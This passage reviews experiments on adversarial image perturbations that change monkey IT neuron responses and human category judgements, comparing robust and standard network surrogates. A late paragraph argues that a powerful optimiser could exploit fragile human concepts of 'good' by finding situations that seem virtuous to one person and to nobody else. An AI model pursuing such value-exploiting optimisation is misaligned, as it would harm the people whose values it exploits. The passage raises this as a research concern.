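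This gap is similar to the tenfold one that Guo and colleagues found between neurons and a standard ResNet50. The two studies do not contradict each other. Yuan and colleagues compared primates with networks that had ordinary training, while the surprising part of Guo and colleagues' later result concerns networks trained on adversarial examples. Yuan and colleagues measured when an image changes category, whereas Guo and colleagues measured how much a single site's response changes.

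Their surrogates were also very different. Yuan and colleagues fitted a standard ResNet-101 to one monkey's responses to about 1,000 images. The fitted model explained around 40% of the variation in responses to new images, but similar models trained only on unaltered images predicted the responses to altered images poorly. Guo and colleagues used a more robust network and retrained it each day on the monkey's responses to the previous perturbations.

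One of Yuan and colleagues' tests shows how a weak search can mislead in the opposite direction. They tried to turn noise patterns into images that the networks would classify as human faces. Their gradient attack needed a mean-squared error of about 5,310 to succeed half the time. Replacing the noise with the nearest face photograph would have taken only about 1,880 and, as they note, would have succeeded every time, so the attack had missed much smaller perturbations. The estimated threshold for people was only 70, so a naive comparison would have made the networks look far more robust than people.

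### Which surrogates work on neurons

A surrogate that predicts a neuron's responses to ordinary images well can still be poor at identifying damaging perturbations. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, using a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. Both predicted IT responses to photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each network to alter ten photographs step by step to raise or lower a site's predicted response.

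In one monkey, the average correlation between the measured responses and the intended steps was 0.855 for the robust network and 0.470 for the standard one. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308. Each average covers only five sites, but the difference was large in both animals. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports similar results from a larger study with five monkeys and ten networks, in which two kinds of adversarially trained network consistently changed the neurons' responses as intended. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up by Prince's group as evidence that robust models give stronger control of neurons.

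Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain how a model can predict a neuron's responses well but control them poorly. Photographs vary a lot in some features and very little in others, especially fine detail. A model can give a low-variation feature far too much weight without making many errors on photographs. A perturbation that follows the model's weights will then use much of its budget to change a feature that does not affect the neuron.

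For example, suppose a neuron's response is x₁, while the fitted model is x₁ + 5x₂. Across photographs, x₁ and x₂ vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. The model's errors have a variance of 0.25, compared with 100 for the neuron's responses, so the model predicts its responses to photographs almost perfectly. But the cosine between the model's gradient, (1, 5), and the neuron's, (1, 0), is about 0.2. The perturbation that most changes the model's output would therefore change the neuron's response by only about 20% as much as the worst-case perturbation of the same size.

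The surrogate's errors are another reason to think that the neural lower bound is loose. In the recordings by Gaziv and colleagues, the surrogate usually predicted larger effects than the neurons showed. They also ran a simulation that replaced the monkey's neurons with units of an artificial network. Even with as many fitting images as ImageNet contains, the ratio of the intended effect to unwanted effects on other units was only a fifth of what the surrogate predicted. This shows that fitting alone can introduce large errors, even when the surrogate and its target are built from the same network. But the one-fifth figure is not a tightness ratio, since the unwanted effects could have grown while the intended effect stayed the same.

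McNeal and Ratan Murty found that standard networks fitted to human brain scans were very sensitive to ℓ2 perturbations of size 5, and that perturbations designed for one such model had little effect on others. Models built from robust networks were less sensitive, and their perturbations transferred better. This supports the choice of a robust surrogate, but the study did not test new images on a brain. Its argument that standard models are unlike the brain also partly assumes that changes people cannot see should not alter the brain's responses. The monkey recordings cast doubt on that assumption, because the neurons responded to perturbations that people could not detect.

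### Small perturbations that change what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested the first explanation, that primate object recognition is fragile. They asked people to sort images into nine animal categories. Perturbations of ℓ2 size 30 generated with an adversarially trained network changed about 90% of the answers, while those from a standard network had little effect. When perturbations from the adversarially trained network were designed to produce a particular category, people picked that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

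Perturbations had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as they changed a similar robust network's. That network differed from the one used for the attack only in its random starting weights and training order, so the perturbations probably transferred to it more easily than to people. The true difference in sensitivity may therefore be less than twofold.

These results show that human perception is less stable than many researchers had assumed, but the perturbations had a size of 30, far larger than those that affected single neurons. Guo and colleagues note that an attacker allowed perturbations larger than 20 can fool people by pasting another object into the image. The human experiments therefore do not show that the tiny perturbations in the monkey study would change what anyone sees.

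Even if networks and people were similarly sensitive to small perturbations, they could still see different categories in the same image. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two networks' answers. Each network matched individual people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images designed to target it, while the majority choice of other participants matched an individual's choice at least 85% of the time. These images were not small perturbations of photographs, so robustness training gave no guarantee about how the networks would classify them.

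Some readers of the monkey study argue that because the cerebral cortex has a broadly similar structure throughout, a person's concept of "good" may be about as fragile as their visual concepts. A machine could then learn a concept of "good" that is at least as robust as a person's. But a powerful optimiser might find situations that strongly activate one person's sense of virtue and seem virtuous to nobody else. If so, learning human values accurately would not be enough to make a machine safe.

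Others have replied that the monkey saw each image for only a tenth of a second, and might have recognised it with more time. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found that viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to people's errors, but they used larger perturbations and did not test longer viewing. None of these experiments tested moral judgement, and Lonnqvist and colleagues' objection also applies to the conclusion about values, because a fragile neuron does not imply a fragile concept.
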